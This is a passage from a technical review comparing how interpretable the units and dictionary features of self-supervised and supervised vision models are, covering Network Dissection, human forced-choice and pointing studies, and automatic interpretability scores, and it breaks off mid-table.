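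Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022), in *Inter-model Interpretability*, tested 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s, a supervised one and an untrained one. They used a later version of Network Dissection in which a segmentation network produces the concept masks. Each ResNet-50 had 2,048 units in its last layer.

The supervised network detected about 90 unique concepts, roughly as many as each of two self-supervised networks, BYOL and DeepCluster-v2. But more than 800 of its units (at least 39%) had a label, compared with fewer than 700 (at most 34%) in each of the other two. MoCo v2 and another self-supervised network, SeLa v2, detected the most unique concepts.

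Here the supervised network had the higher total, whereas in Dai and colleagues' study MoCo v2 did. The results don't strictly conflict, because the studies used different self-supervised networks and different versions of the method. But they show that "self-supervised" is too broad a label to predict how many units will match a concept. The gap in totals was also modest, much smaller than the 2017 comparison might suggest.

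SimCLR is the exception, as its two versions matched fewer concepts than the untrained network, even though a linear probe on its features reaches about 69% accuracy on ImageNet. Mustapha and colleagues suggest that SimCLR encodes information differently from the other models. It may spread concepts across combinations of units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed that rotating a layer's axes can remove most of its detectors without removing any information.

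The untrained network also shows that units can match concepts by accident. Its few detectors were for common things such as sky, floor and person, but the images that activated them most had no visible theme. Some matches in trained networks are probably accidental too. Subtracting an untrained network's count from a trained network's would be a crude correction, but it wouldn't show which of the trained network's labels are wrong.

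### Attribute scores for self-supervised transformers

Network Dissection was designed for convolutional units. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) uses a different method that also works on vision transformers, and one of its results favours self-supervision.

Yang and Wang ask a language model to list the visual attributes of each class, such as a dog's wet nose or floppy ears, and arrange them in a tree. Then they collect images of each attribute, using a search engine or an image generator, and compute their embeddings with the vision model. For a new photograph, they find the attribute images whose embeddings are nearest to the photograph's. Those attributes form a smaller tree that serves as the explanation for the model's predicted class. They compare this tree with attributes that human annotators have checked.

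They applied this to self-supervised networks with a linear probe on top, and to supervised networks of the same architectures. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. A higher attribute score means the explanation has more in common with the human-checked tree.

| Network | Training method | Classification accuracy | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | DINO | 77.0% | 52.05 |
| ViT-S/16 | Class labels | 77.9% | 50.34 |
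| ViT-S/16 | MoCo v3 | 73.2% | 49.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 76.1% | 51.19 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3% | 50.71 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.2% | 46.53 |

The DINO transformer scored higher than the supervised one despite being slightly less accurate, and it also scored higher on two other measures of similarity between trees. The MoCo v3 transformer scored lower than the supervised one, so Yang and Wang generalise too far when they conclude that self-supervised transformers separate, or disentangle, attributes better than supervised ones. All five self-supervised ResNet-50s they tested also scored lower than the supervised ResNet-50.

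The scores are also hard to interpret. They tend to rise with classification accuracy, probably because a wrong class leads to a tree of wrong attributes. For the supervised transformer, a random baseline scored 48.53, and the full method added only 1.8 points. DINO's lead of 1.7 points is large compared with that gain, but such a small gain over random could also mean that the measure isn't very sensitive to what the model has learned about attributes.

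More fundamentally, the method uses distances between whole embeddings, so, like feature inversion, it can't show what individual units respond to. The result suggests that DINO places photographs near images of the right attributes, but not that its units are easy to interpret.

### Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Neuroscientists find face-selective brain regions by comparing responses to faces with responses to other kinds of picture. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied this procedure to neural networks. They showed each network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and looked for units that responded significantly more to one category than to the others.

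Their main model was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, which they regard as contrastive in effect. In one of its later layers, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of the units were selective, and their selectivity was weaker and didn't carry over to a second set of pictures. A second self-supervised AlexNet, trained with IPCL, also developed units selective for all four categories, though fewer for bodies.

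These units also mattered for recognition. Prince and colleagues set all the face-selective units to zero and measured how well a linear classifier on top of the network recognised ImageNet's classes. For the ten classes affected most, the share of photographs with the right class among the classifier's top five guesses fell by 53 percentage points. Removing the scene-selective units instead didn't reduce accuracy on these classes. Removing the same number of random units didn't selectively affect particular classes.

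These findings refute the claim that units for recognisable categories emerge only when a network is trained with labels. They don't show that such units are as common in self-supervised networks as in supervised ones. Prince and colleagues also found them in a supervised AlexNet, but they were trying to explain selectivity in the brain, not to compare the two kinds of training.

The category names are also only approximate. Removing the face-selective units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. Removing the word-selective units affected recognition of insects as well as padlocks and dust jackets. Some mismatch is unavoidable because ImageNet has no class for faces or words. But someone who knew only the name "word-selective" would be unlikely to predict that these units help to recognise insects.

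In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) tested the names more thoroughly in eight self-supervised ResNet-50s. On average, 3.6% of final-layer units were face-selective and 3.2% scene-selective. These figures aren't comparable with Prince and colleagues' 35.7%, because their study covered four categories in a different network and used a different statistical test.

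The face-selective units responded more to animal faces, and to objects that happen to look like faces, than to similar objects without that resemblance. They responded significantly more to cartoon faces than to ordinary objects in only one of the eight networks, and less in four. They responded more to pictures of eyes alone than to objects in four networks, and less in three. They also responded more to curved textures than to straight-edged ones, even without a face in the picture. "Face" is therefore a useful first description of these units, but it would lead to wrong predictions about some new images.

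Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, explain why calling a unit category-selective gives little information about how it responds. A unit that responds only to faces counts as face-selective, but so can one that responds to almost everything and slightly more to faces. They found selective units in all 36 trained networks they examined, which varied in architecture and training objective. With a strict threshold, they found none in the 20 untrained networks. But the selective units' responses to a wide range of natural images varied substantially between networks and depended strongly on which pictures the researchers had used to find the units.

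### Concepts without a name

Both Network Dissection and the tests for selectivity begin with a list of concepts, so they don't count a unit's consistent response to something outside the list. Mustapha and colleagues found units that responded to pianos, but the program didn't label any unit as a piano detector. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the example of the corner of a room, which is easy to recognise but has no single-word name. A unit may also be too specific to count, for example if it responds only to the legs of wooden stools and so overlaps too little with "chair".

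The list can also affect whether a contrastive unit appears to detect a whole object or only part of one. Broden ignores distinctions such as "left" and "top", so a unit for the left half of a person could at best count as a detector for "person". The later version that Mustapha and colleagues used includes "person-left", so the same unit might count as a detector for that part.

These omissions probably don't affect all networks equally. Most ImageNet classes are objects, and objects are the largest group of concepts in Broden. Training a classifier on ImageNet therefore rewards distinctions much like the ones Network Dissection tests for. A self-supervised network may benefit just as much from units that respond to lighting, blur or position in the frame, none of which Broden lists. If such a network has fewer detectors, its units may be harder to interpret, or they may respond consistently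 to things Broden leaves out.

This bias makes the results in favour of self-supervision more persuasive, because MoCo v2 had more detectors than a supervised classifier even though the list of concepts probably suits the classifier better. The shortage of object detectors in the early networks is weaker evidence, because a unit without a label may detect a concept that isn't on the list.

A longer list would label more units, but it would also allow more accidental matches like those in the untrained network. Showing people the images that most activate the unlabelled units would be more informative. Zhou, Bau and colleagues had people describe the units of supervised AlexNets, and raters accepted a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier. They didn't repeat this check on the self-supervised networks, so their results can't show how many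 of those networks' unlabelled units people would understand.

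## Matching tests with people and automatic scores

A more direct test of what people understand is to show them some examples and ask them to recognise another, as Borowski and colleagues did with single units of GoogLeNet. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) ran a similar test on two self-supervised networks, using groups of images instead of units.

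### Learning a cluster from examples

One of the networks, SeLa, sorts images into 3,000 clusters as part of its training. The other, MoCo, doesn't produce clusters, so Laina and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group images with similar output vectors into 3,000 clusters.

In each trial, a participant saw ten random images from a cluster and two new images, one from the same cluster and one random image from outside it. The participant then chose the new image that belonged with the ten. A cluster counts as learnable if people usually choose correctly.

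The researchers also measured how closely each cluster matched ImageNet's classes. If $H$ is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in a cluster, which is zero when all the images share a label and rises as they spread over more labels, the cluster's purity is

$$\Pi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

A cluster with only one class has a purity of 1, one split evenly between ten classes has a purity of 0.67, and one split evenly between 100 has a purity of 0.33. Laina and colleagues tested ten clusters from each network in each of seven purity bands, along with 20 ImageNet classes for comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers in some of these bands, including two variants of the test.

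| Group of images | Ten examples | Written description instead of examples | Ten examples, wrong answer from the most similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 55.3% |
| SeLa, purity 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 95.3% | 60.0% |
| SeLa, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 72.2% |
| MoCo, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| MoCo, purity 0.4–0.5 | 93.8% | 95.0% | 63.2% |
| MoCo, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 74.8% |
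| ImageNet classes | 99.0% | 95.6% | – |

When the wrong answers were chosen at random, people had real trouble only with the least pure clusters, which often contained blurry or grainy photographs. They did well on many clusters that don't correspond to any ImageNet class. One SeLa cluster, for example, consists of babies, but its most common label is "bassinet" because ImageNet has no class for babies. Both networks also tended to group dogs by fur, colour, setting, activity or pose rather than by breed. A method that relies on ImageNet's labels would undervalue such clusters.

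Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75% when the wrong answer came from the most similar cluster. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet has classes, so the nearest cluster often showed the same thing, and the drop doesn't mean that the clusters were incoherent. Someone may see that a cluster contains penguins but be unable to tell it from a second cluster of penguins. The drop does show that people who recognise a cluster's theme often can't tell where the boundaries between the network's clusters lie.

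### Describing a cluster in words

Laina and colleagues distinguish learnability from describability. Describability is how well people do the same task when given a short written description instead of examples. Participants given descriptions written by people were 94–99% accurate in every purity band above the lowest, about as accurate as with examples.

In the lowest band, descriptions helped with SeLa's clusters but were worse than examples for MoCo's. A phrase such as "low quality photo" can name a theme that is easy to miss in ten pictures. But people may also notice a resemblance that the description leaves out. Even ImageNet's class names helped slightly less than examples, perhaps because some are misleading. For example, one of the 20 classes was "admiral", which in ImageNet is a butterfly.

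These results are among the most favourable for self-supervised models, but they have three limitations. Laina and colleagues tested the same number of clusters in every purity band, however many it contained, so the results don't show how learnable a typical cluster is. They also didn't test clusters from a supervised network. Most importantly, they tested clusters rather than units. MoCo's clusters, like the results of feature inversion, depend only on the distances between vectors, so they could be learnable even if nobody could interpret MoCo's units.

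### Nine models and no gain from scale

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models by testing single units. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Seven were trained on ImageNet labels. The other two, both versions of CLIP, were trained on 400 million captioned images.

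The study found that larger models didn't have clearer units, although having more units to divide features between might be expected to make each unit clearer. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model, and most of the differences between models weren't significant. People scored slightly lower on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, although the newer models classify images much more accurately. More training data didn't make units clearer either.

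Training data seemed to affect which layers were easiest to interpret. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in earlier layers. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed much weaker trends. A study that examines only the last layer could therefore rank CLIP higher than a study that averages over all layers would.

Individual units varied in interpretability much more than model averages did, so Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that might explain the variation. They found no reliable relationship between a unit's interpretability and measures of how concentrated its activation is in one part of the image, such as the local contrast of its activation map. They tested these measures because concentrated activation might help people see what to look for. They also found no meaningful relationship between interpretability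 and how sparse a unit's activations are, even though units with sparser activations respond to something more specific.

These two findings are relevant to self-supervised models because the contrastive network in You's thesis had less sparse activations than its supervised counterpart. If sparseness doesn't predict how well people understand a unit, this difference may matter less than it seems. However, the test may not have been sensitive to where a unit fires, since participants chose between whole photographs and never pointed to anything. Concentrated activations could still help people who have to click on the right place in an image.

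### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost around $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed replacing human participants with a computation. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) developed this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score and checked it against people's responses for the nine models.

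The score simulates the forced-choice test. Let $E^+$ be the nine example images that strongly activate a unit and $E^-$ the nine that activate it least. The two new images are $q^+$, which activates the unit strongly, and $q^-$, which doesn't. A model called DreamSim, trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look, compares each new image with all the examples. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of image $q$ to the set $E$. For each new image, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strongly activating examples than the others:

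$$\Delta^+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta^- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

It then converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, and averages this over $N = 20$ trials with different images:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps zero to 0.5 and large positive numbers to values near 1. The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the probability rises. It is the only number the researchers fitted to human responses, using 5% of the tested units.

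Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating examples and 0.30 to the others, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta^+$ is 0.30 and $\Delta^-$ is −0.10. The difference is 0.40, so the simulated participant is more likely to be right than wrong.

The score agreed closely with human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across model averages and 0.80 across individual units. Human accuracy for each unit comes from about 30 responses, so even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 across units.

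Zimmermann and colleagues also used the automatic score to predict how well people would do on untested units. In both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 people take the test. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

Other automatic measures include "clarity" and "polysemanticity", which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates separately. Clarity is how easily people can see the common theme in a feature's example images, and polysemanticity is whether the images show several distinct themes. User studies compared both measures with human judgements.

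### Scores for 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the Machine Interpretability Score for more than 70 million units in 835 models. The model averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in most models, so the averages differed mainly because some models had more units that were very hard to interpret.

Models that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between about −0.5 and −0.6. The human study found no such trend with photographs, but it tested only nine models, which is too few to detect a moderate trend.

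A similar pattern appeared while a single ResNet-50 was learning. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined over the remaining 99 passes as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. This explanation is plausible and fits the images for the units whose scores fell most, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

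The data don't support extending this trend to self-supervised models such as DINOv3, which are highly capable and might be expected to score low, because all 835 models had at least been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning continues training on a new task and usually changes weights throughout the network. Some versions of BEiT, SEER and ConvNeXt V2 in the study started with self-supervised pretraining, but they were scored after they had also learned from labels. The study therefore provides no comparison between frozen self-supervised models and supervised ones.

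The calculation needs no class labels and takes less than an hour per model on average on one GPU, so such a comparison would need little compute. People would still need to check the results, because the score has been validated only on models trained with labels or captions, and DreamSim measures the similarity of whole images. If self-supervised units respond more often to a small detail or a position in the frame, people might notice a pattern that DreamSim misses.

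### A flaw in the forced-choice test

People can choose the correct image by elimination, without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the new images does too, the other image is probably correct, whatever the unit responds to. But both the human test and the automatic score assume that someone who chooses correctly has understood the unit.

Colin and colleagues measured the effect of elimination in a control experiment for their 2026 study. They repeated the test on two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000). These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so without elimination people should score about 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

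The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, which makes raw scores hard to compare. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 gained more over the control, at 26 to 27 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

Subtraction isn't the only possible correction. Suppose that people understand the unit in a share $k$ of trials and do only as well as in the control experiment in the rest. If $b$ is the control score, the overall score is $k + (1-k)b$, so

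$$k = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control experiment is strong evidence that a three-point gap in raw scores means little, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness. Its central quantity can be rearranged as

$$\Delta^+ - \Delta^- = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\big]$$

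The first bracket (0.25 in the example above) measures what the strongly activating examples contribute, and the second (0.15) measures elimination. If the strongly activating examples were uninformative, the first would be close to zero, but the second would still push the score above 0.5. Close agreement with human accuracy doesn't rule out this effect, since people use elimination too. Many of the 835 model averages differ by only a few hundredths, and these gaps may partly reflect differences in how easy elimination is.

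### Neurons compared with dictionary features

Tests on units can also miss a model's clear features if those features don't line up with its units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find dictionary features easier to recognise than units in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They used two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16, and 392 people completed the experiments.

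They learned their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few directions, with no negative values in the directions or their strengths. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then used the forced-choice test to compare the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

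In the second and third experiments, they also tried to make elimination harder by choosing weakly activating examples from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. If both sets show dogs, for instance, knowing that an image contains a dog doesn't help.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
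| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features did better every time, and their lead tended to grow in deeper layers. With matched categories, the gap in ResNet-50 nearly doubled, which suggests that elimination had made the difference look smaller than it was. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching only partly solved the problem.

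The comparison between the networks also depended on whether it used neurons or dictionary features. The two networks' neurons did not differ significantly in how easy they were to recognise, but ResNet-50's dictionary features were easier to recognise than VGG16's. On the Machine Interpretability Score, which measures units, VGG16 had scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 (0.893 against 0.874).

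To explain this, the researchers measured how far each dictionary direction $d$ is spread over a layer's $p$ units:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the direction's weights and $\|d\|_2$ is its length. In a layer with four units, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it is a single unit, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average scores were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition, although features can be spread over several units without it.

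The same problem could affect comparisons between self-supervised and supervised models. Mustapha and colleagues suspected that SimCLR spreads features over more units. If self-supervised training does this, testing individual units would make the model's features look less interpretable than they are.

How much a dictionary helps may depend on the layer. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 layer whose units scored 0.854 on average, and the dictionary features averaged up to 0.922. They saw no strong benefit in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.912.

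Colin and colleagues' selection method may also have favoured the dictionary features. They derived each direction from images that already activated one neuron strongly, and kept the direction that dominated those images most often. A random entry from a dictionary learned on a full layer might be harder to recognise.

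## The 2026 human comparison of six vision transformers

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues tested dictionary features instead of single units, which most forced-choice tests cover but which may not correspond to a model's features. They asked participants to click on a place in a photograph or write a description, so participants could not succeed by eliminating wrong answers, as they can in a forced-choice test. The study is the most direct comparison of self-supervised and supervised models so far, because people judged both kinds by the same procedure.

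### Choosing the features

Two of the six models, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, learned from class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. ViT-S/16 is smaller than the other five, which are all about the same size. For each model, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of one late layer. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had coordinates.

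To decide which features to test, the researchers chose one random photograph from each of 559 broader categories that cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a linear probe on each model and calculated how much every dictionary feature contributed to the probe's prediction for each photograph. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 that raises the score for "mud turtle" by 0.2 per unit contributes 0.6.

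The researchers kept the three features that contributed most to each prediction, which gave 1,677 pairs of photograph and feature per model. They left out features active on more than 10% of patches. Some features appeared in more than one pair, so the number of distinct features was lower, ranging from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in ViT-B.

This method compares features that do similar jobs, such as helping to recognise the same turtle. A random sample from each dictionary wouldn't guarantee that. The disadvantage is that the choice of features depends on ImageNet's classes, which the two supervised models learned in training.

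Colin and colleagues also preferred to test many features with few responses each. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, they simulated smaller designs by resampling the responses. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.014 with 30 neurons, and 0.028 with all 80 but only three trials on one image for each. Each model's average should therefore be fairly stable, but a single feature's score may depend on one or two clicks.

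### Pointing and describing

Before each response, participants studied a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and their heatmaps. Colin and colleagues made the synthetic images with MACO and the heatmaps with RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of a photograph, records the feature's activation each time, and combines the results to show which regions raise the activation when visible.

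In the pointing task, participants then clicked on a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. Participants had to get at least four of six practice trials right, pass all four attention checks, and finish in a normal amount of time. Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that 228 people contributed to the pointing results, about 40 per model.

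The score for a click depends on how bright the heatmap of the new photograph is at that point. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Colin and colleagues set the score at the mean to 0.5 and stretched the scale on either side:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

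Suppose the mean is at percentile 0.6. A click at percentile 0.9 is three quarters of the way from the mean to the brightest pixel's percentile, so it scores 0.875. A click at percentile 0.3 is halfway from the mean to the bottom, so it scores 0.25. A model's localizability is its median score over all trials, expressed as a percentage.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicking wouldn't usually average 0.5. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Colin and colleagues stated that it would, and they dropped the claim in the revision. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is

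$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

This is 0.45 when $p_\mu$ is 0.6, and 0.35 when $p_\mu$ is 0.8. If a heatmap has one small bright spot, most pixels are darker than the mean and $p_\mu$ is high. Guessing therefore scores lower on features that fire in a small area. The supervised models' features tended to fire in small areas, so the flaw probably puts these models at a disadvantage and can't explain their lead.

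No feature has a correct description to compare answers with, so Colin and colleagues used two indirect scores, plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they cropped a 96-by-96-pixel square around the brightest point of each of the nine heatmaps and used CLIP to measure how well the description matched these crops. Descriptions paired with crops for a different feature averaged 0.19, which serves as the chance level. For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The describing task covered about 300 features per model, spread evenly over the range of localizability scores.

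### The scores

| Model | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | **86.0** | 0.273 | **0.519** | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | **0.274** | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
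| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | **3.68** |

ViT-B scored higher on localizability, plausibility and agreement than all four models trained without class labels. If the mean of a typical heatmap is at percentile 0.6, the median click for ViT-B landed where the heatmap was brighter than in about 89% of the photograph, compared with 77% for DINOv2. People could therefore locate many DINOv2 features reasonably well.

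The pilot may show how much the dictionary helped. The 80 DINOv2 neurons in the pilot averaged 0.56. If that figure is on the same scale as the main study's scores, people could barely locate DINOv2's neurons but did much better with its dictionary features.

The gaps also varied a lot. DINOv2 and SigLIP were about 15 points behind ViT-B on localizability, while DINOv3 and CLIP were about 6 points behind it and less than one point behind ViT-S. The two supervised models differed by almost 6 points, so model size may matter as much as the type of training. In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that every foundation model fell below the supervised baselines. In the revision, they limited the comparison to the supervised model of matching size and added "generally".

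DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement but the highest confidence. People were slightly more sure of their descriptions of its features than of ViT-B's, even though the descriptions matched the images less well and differed more from each other. Someone who browses DINOv2's features and thinks most of them make sense may therefore be mistaken. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that whether people can understand a model has to be measured and can't be inferred.

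The two tasks ranked the models similarly. Localizability correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82. The result is therefore less likely to depend on how the researchers scored clicks, although both tasks used the same images and heatmaps.

### Locality

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that could predict these scores. The strongest predictor was locality, which is how far a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image. They measured it with the Hoyer formula, which they had used in 2024 to measure how far a dictionary direction is spread over units. Here they applied it to the pixels of a heatmap, so the result is 1 if all the activation is on one pixel and 0 if it is spread equally over all pixels.

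In a heatmap with four pixels, for example, values of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 give a locality of 0.90, while values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.17. Colin and colleagues averaged locality over each feature's nine heatmaps, then over all the model's features.

Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The study's proposed explanation is that a feature that fires on a small region, such as an ear or a patch of bark, shows people what to look at. When a feature fires across half the photograph, people have to guess what the bright areas have in common.

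Part of this relationship could come from the heatmaps, since the researchers used RISE heatmaps to measure locality, score the clicks and choose the crops for plausibility. The correlation with agreement is more convincing because the agreement score compares only participants' descriptions. But participants saw the heatmaps before describing them, and a small bright spot may lead people to write similar descriptions even if they are wrong.

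The Hoyer formula also ignores where the bright pixels are, so two bright pixels get the same value whether they are side by side or in opposite corners. To check whether grouping matters, Colin and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps compress as image files, since a few solid patches take less space than scattered dots. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to have higher scores, but the correlation was significant only for agreement.

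Zimmermann and colleagues found that concentrated activation doesn't predict how well people understand a unit. In their data, the correlations between accuracy and the local contrast of a unit's activation maps ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14. This seems to conflict with the results of Colin and colleagues, but Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units within each network, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six models. A property can correlate with scores across models without affecting the scores of features within a model.

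The tasks also differed, since participants in the older study saw no heatmaps and never had to point to anything. Zimmermann and colleagues tested single units, some of which probably respond to several things even if they fire only in a small area.

A better test would check whether the more local features within each model get higher scores. With around 1,000 features per model, it would have far more statistical power than a comparison of six averages. The first version of the paper included a promise to release the individual responses, which would make this test possible.

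### Agreement with human similarity judgments

Interpretability also correlated with how closely a model agrees with people about which things are broadly alike. In an odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. The model's choice is the picture whose embedding is furthest from the others. Coarse-grained tests use pictures from very different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine-grained tests use similar pictures, such as two species of butterfly.

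The table shows the correlation of each property with each of the three interpretability scores. Bold marks the correlations that Colin and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level. THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS are datasets of human similarity judgments.

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | **0.91** | **0.99** | **0.82** |
| Coarse-grained similarity (THINGS) | **0.84** | **0.85** | **0.85** |
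| Coarse-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine-grained similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling every pixel | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

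Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand when a model's broad categories match people's. On THINGS, ViT-B and CLIP matched people's choices on about 51% of triplets, DINOv3 on 43%, DINOv2 on 42% and SigLIP on 41%, where guessing gives 33%. CLIP did as well as ViT-B here but scored 6 points lower on localizability, so sharing people's broad categories can't be the full explanation.

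The evidence for this property is also weaker than for locality. The correlation with localizability drops from 0.84 to 0.77 and is no longer significant when calculated from the models' ranks instead of their scores. Correlations on the second coarse-grained dataset were lower, and none were significant.

### What six models can show

With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so the lack of a significant correlation is hard to interpret. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, no relationship, or a moderate positive one. Colin and colleagues state that the gap is "not a capability tradeoff", but six models are too few to establish that. Accuracy at labelling every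 pixel correlates at −0.77 with plausibility, which if anything suggests a trade-off.

The same uncertainty applies to the positive results. For coarse-grained similarity and localizability, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse-grained similarity may also be correlated across models. Six models aren't enough to separate their effects.

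Thousands of responses can establish that ViT-B's features are easier to locate than DINOv2's, but six models are too few to show that supervised models in general have this advantage. If the type of training made no difference, the two supervised models would still take the top two places by chance one time in 15.

### Checks on the heatmaps, dictionaries and descriptions

A heatmap only estimates where a feature fires, so Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. HSIC also covers parts of the photograph, but it measures the statistical dependence between what is covered and how strongly the feature responds. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on each model from a different random start. They counted a feature as stable if the new dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5, and recalculated localizability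 for the stable features alone.

| Model | Main score | With HSIC heatmaps | Stable features only | Share of features that are stable | Reconstruction ($R^2$) |
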